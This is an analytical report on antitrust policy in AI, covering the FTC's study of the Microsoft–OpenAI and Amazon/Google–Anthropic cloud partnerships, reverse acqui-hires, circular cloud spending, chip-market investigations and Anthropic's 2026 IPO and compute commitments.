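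A power to block models would affect open ones most. A company can switch off a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it. A regulator would therefore have to decide whether to block an open model before its release. Garcia and colleagues want both a strong regulator and protection for open-source AI, but do not discuss how the two might conflict.

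They describe human-level AI and a hostile superintelligence as unlikely events that would have a high impact. They accept that governments need to reduce the risk of human extinction, but say that this cannot be the only priority, because such high stakes can draw attention away from harms that are already happening, such as discrimination and disinformation. They add that work on present harms can improve long-term understanding of the technology. Working on both is sensible, but how much each deserves depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and they give no argument for calling it unlikely. By September 2026, some leading developers were acting as if the danger was serious. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

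Competition may itself add to the danger. Sieker and colleagues also worry about concentration, but they blame rivalry between companies for a race to build more capable models, often with little regard for safety. If OpenAI and Anthropic both slow down, there is less pressure to cut corners on safety, but agreements between rivals to hold back their products normally raise concerns under competition law. Garcia and colleagues ask for both more competition and protection against catastrophe, but do not say which should take priority when the two conflict.

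## Partnerships and acquisitions: what happened from 2024 to 2026

Congress had enacted none of these remedies when the FTC turned to its existing power under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to hand over documents and answer questions without accusing them of breaking the law. On 25 January 2024 the FTC announced that its commissioners had voted 3-0 to send such orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. The orders concerned Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and the investments by Amazon and Google in Anthropic. They allowed the FTC to demand the contracts and the documents in which executives explained why they wanted them, whereas its 2023 cloud inquiry had relied on voluntary responses.

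Public Knowledge welcomed the study the same day in a statement by Elise Phillips, a policy counsel there, not Slaiman. Phillips said that incumbents own both large stores of user data and the main cloud infrastructure, which raises the question of whether the market is ready for healthy competition. Her argument combines Slaiman's 2021 argument about data with the 2023 concern about computing power.

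Twenty-three other advocacy groups, including Demand Progress and the Open Markets Institute, had already gone further. They sent a letter to the FTC and the Justice Department on 20 December 2023, urging them to investigate after Microsoft gained a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board. Public Knowledge did not sign the letter. The groups argued that an observer hears confidential plans and can press for an outcome without a vote. They also suspected that large companies were buying minority stakes to avoid the scrutiny a full purchase would bring.

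### How a partnership can do the work of a merger

In September 2024, Public Knowledge responded to a request from the FTC and the Justice Department for comments on serial acquisitions. It filed jointly with the Responsible Online Commerce Coalition, a group of businesses that sell through Amazon and other platforms. Only the two organisations signed the filing, and Public Knowledge's web page for it, *AI and Competition Comments*, names no author. The filing is not Slaiman's own, but it cites her twice, for testimony on vertical mergers and for a July 2023 article, *Challenging Big Tech in the Age of AI*.

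A company can build a dominant position through a series of acquisitions that are each too small to concern a regulator. Public Knowledge and the coalition think the largest technology companies are doing this in AI, partly through partnerships instead of acquisitions. They describe some partnerships as de facto vertical mergers, because these deals tie a supplier to its customer much as a merger would. They don't explain how this causes harm, but the most likely way is that a cloud provider favours the developers it has invested in, as Vipra and Myers West had warned.

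A deal can also remove a future rival. In what the filing calls a reverse acqui-hire, a large company hires a startup's staff and usually licenses its technology without buying the startup. Amazon hired 66% of the employees of the AI startup Adept this way. Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection brought over Inflection's chief executive to run a Microsoft AI division. After such a deal, the startup still formally exists, but the people who might have built a competing product work for the large company.

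American law requires companies to notify the government before completing certain large mergers. In their legal analysis *Cloud service-AI partnerships*, Weber and Levesque explain why this rule did not apply to the three deals in the FTC's study. Microsoft's investment did not give it control of OpenAI, and OpenAI was exempt as a nonprofit. Amazon and Google used convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares, and investors do not have to report such loans until they convert. Commissioner Slaughter, whom Slaiman went to advise that year, criticised the companies for structuring their deals to avoid notification. She added that a deal could be anticompetitive even if nobody had to report it.

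In the September filing, Public Knowledge and the coalition ask the two agencies to investigate the full effect of these deals, whether or not the companies had to report them. They want the agencies to look especially closely at deals with young companies that might become competitors, and to block some agreements they might allow in other industries. They do not ask for a new law or for the government to unwind any existing deal.

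Their evidence is uneven. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI clearly matters, but they also cite its $15 million investment in the French developer Mistral, which could hardly have bought much influence. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 was an ordinary acquisition. They also don't consider what would have happened to these startups without the money. If a startup would have closed anyway, competition loses little when Amazon hires its engineers. Britain's competition authority opened cases on Microsoft's deal with Inflection and on both Anthropic partnerships in 2024, and had closed all three by January 2025.

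### What FTC staff found in the contracts

The FTC published its staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* on 17 January 2025. Staff blacked out many names and figures to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which company wrote a document. Staff took the deal sizes from public reports.

| Deal | Reported investment | Developer's reported cloud commitment |
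|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, excluding any commitment tied to the second half of the investment |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The investments gave the providers influence that fell short of ownership. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft's profit from OpenAI was reportedly capped at $92 billion. At least one contract let a provider's executives advise the developer, and at least one entitled the provider to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat at OpenAI in July 2024 but said it would keep receiving information. Staff noted that providers used these rights to different extents.

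Under at least one deal, the developer could not in practice release a new model through its own service before the model reached its investor's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its direct customers. Such terms make it hard for a developer to use its best work to draw business away from its investor's platform.

The providers also learned a lot about their partners. At least one could see customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. Some received details of how their partner built its models, and one respondent called engineers working inside the other company "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One provider planned to train its own models on its partner's output. All three providers develop their own models, and one noted that its partner still saw it as a competitive threat.

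This resembles Slaiman's 2021 complaint about merchants who must give their sales data to a platform that competes with them. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, received billions of dollars in return and could negotiate the terms. The comparison fits smaller developers better. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each run a marketplace where cloud customers choose among many companies' models. Microsoft's marketplace offered nearly 1,700 models in 2024. The owner of a marketplace can see which models customers use. FTC staff found that at least one provider tracked how its own models did against other companies' models and used the figures in business decisions. The staff left open whether any provider had copied a model because it was popular.

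### From investment to cloud spending

Amazon's first investment in Anthropic was $4 billion. In a September 2023 contract, Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. By the end of that period, Amazon would have received as much in cloud revenue as it had invested, and it would still own its stake.

Amazon has to supply the computing. If that cost it $2.5 billion, for example, that would be the real price of its nominally $4 billion stake. FTC staff call this circular spending and say that the provider is in effect investing computing power. Anthropic needed the computing and would have had to buy it from somebody, but the commitment ensured that Amazon got the business.

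At least one company had said publicly that separate teams handled its investments and its cloud contracts. But staff saw signs in the internal documents that several companies regarded the two as linked. One provider listed the large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. According to another document, such a deal carries little risk because the provider could rent the equipment to other customers or use it itself if the developer ran out of money.

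In November 2024 Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic, which made Amazon its primary training partner and agreed to train and run future models on Amazon's own chips. Customers can use those chips only through Amazon's cloud, and switching to other chips requires them to rework code, as it does for Nvidia's customers. Moving between clouds is slow even without a change of chips. In July 2019 OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and it seems to have still been moving them 17 months later. But Anthropic's deal also gives Nvidia more competition by providing a large customer for Amazon's chips, and Anthropic kept Google as a second supplier.

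FTC staff document investment tied to cloud spending, but they do not document a case like Garcia and colleagues' hypothetical, in which a provider refuses capacity to a developer that will not give up equity. The staff write that it is "not clear" whether developers could have obtained computing and capital without accepting the other terms.

The documents do show that startups were short of chips. In 2023 one provider admitted internally that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips in bursts and couldn't sign long contracts. According to another document, the shortage was partly due to a few large customers hoarding chips that they got at steep discounts. A developer told reporters late that year that nobody could rent AI servers from a major provider without an existing contract or payment in advance. Startups therefore needed enough cash to commit early, and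 a rich investor is one way to get it. This mechanism is weaker than the one Garcia and colleagues described, but it could produce much the same result.

### The dissent and the case for partnerships

All five commissioners voted to publish the staff report, but the two Republicans rejected its fifth section, in which staff discuss how the deals might affect competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Melissa Holyoak joined, Ferguson (2025) argued that a study of three partnerships, completed within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry. Staff had themselves written that the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope. Ferguson advised readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

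Ferguson is right about the forecasts, which staff hedge so heavily that they would be hard to disprove. But the same section contains some of the most useful evidence, including the provider's admission about startups, and a reader who took his advice would miss it. Ferguson also thought AI might be the biggest challenge yet to the technology companies' dominance, and he wanted the FTC to make sure they did not control the companies developing it.

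Before the staff report, the think tank ITIF argued in its *Comments to the US Department of Justice Antitrust Division* (2024) that such partnerships help competition. It said that companies working at several layers of the AI stack can combine products at lower cost and have a strong reason to keep every layer working well, because a failure in one spoils the others. In its view, partners have similar incentives.

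ITIF gave the example of Amazon's investment in Anthropic. Anthropic also sold its models through Google's cloud, and Amazon's marketplace offered models from Meta, Mistral and others, so neither company had shut out the other's competitors. ITIF added that the investment did not reduce Amazon's incentive to develop its own models, since it was reportedly training a very large one.

This is a good defence of that deal, but a weaker defence of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, which made Microsoft the exclusive cloud provider from 2019. The exclusivity did not last, since OpenAI later signed with CoreWeave and Oracle. The point about incentives looks doubtful as a general rule. FTC staff describe a meeting at which one provider's executives agreed that it made no sense to pay for generative AI twice, having already invested in their partner. Customers lost a competitor if that provider would otherwise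 have built a strong model, but very little if it would have built a poor one.

### Enforcement turns to chips

The FTC published the report three days before President Trump took office. Weber and Levesque were unsure how significant it was because the new administration put more weight on AI innovation and American dominance in AI. But its officials did not give up on antitrust law. Mintz's *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater's Keynote Address* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports a speech in which Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that competition, not monopoly, drives American innovation. She warned against backing monopolies in the name of national security as a way to compete with China.

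The American investigations that Bologa describes in December 2026 concern chip companies, not the three partnerships. The FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs that other companies depend on and competes with some of those companies in data-centre chips. A cloud provider has a similar conflict of interest when it sells its own models alongside its customers'.

The Justice Department is asking about Nvidia's $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, a platform through which developers share open models. Bologa writes that officials want to know whether Nvidia could lock up an important distribution channel, or tie the developers who use it to Nvidia's chips. Open models, in which Garcia and colleagues placed hope, would help startups less if the main place to find them steered everyone towards one chipmaker. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to other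 companies' hardware.

European officials are examining that promise, and ten civil society groups have asked for a full investigation. The officials face the same obstacle that American officials met with the AI partnerships. EU merger review normally applies only when at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in turnover within the EU, and Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about $150 million. Nvidia agreed to pay about 86 times that revenue, so it clearly values the platform for much more than its current sales. The EU has reviewed a Nvidia purchase below the threshold before, when Nvidia bought the Israeli company Run:ai. Nvidia challenged that review, and the European Court of Justice is due to rule in December 2026. A win for Nvidia would make it harder for the EU to review purchases of small companies that are very important to their markets.

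Slaiman appears to have made no public statement about competition in AI since she left Public Knowledge.

### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that it raised about $81 billion and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. Three years earlier it had been a startup that needed Amazon's and Google's money. It has no search engine, social network or phone of its own. The incumbents' control of data and computing power did not stop it from growing this large, although any shares that Amazon and Google kept have risen in value.

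Anthropic still depends heavily on suppliers. Fortune, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026), put its future commitments at about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A filing of 10 November raised the figure slightly. About half of the new total is due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The $4 billion that Anthropic promised Amazon in 2023 is less than 0.5 per cent of that total.

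Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the total, almost a quarter, depends on contractual conditions or can be terminated. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total leaves out another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments.

The payments due soonest give a better idea of the burden. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion, so it has to keep growing to cover those payments, even before it pays its staff. Revenue that quarter was about 47% higher than in the previous one, but Anthropic also went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

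Bargaining power depends on more than the size of the commitments. A company that owes most of the money to one provider is in a weak position if that provider raises its prices or wants the chips for its own models. A company with several suppliers can bargain, and a provider that has built data centres for Anthropic would also suffer if Anthropic left, but few startups have that kind of leverage.
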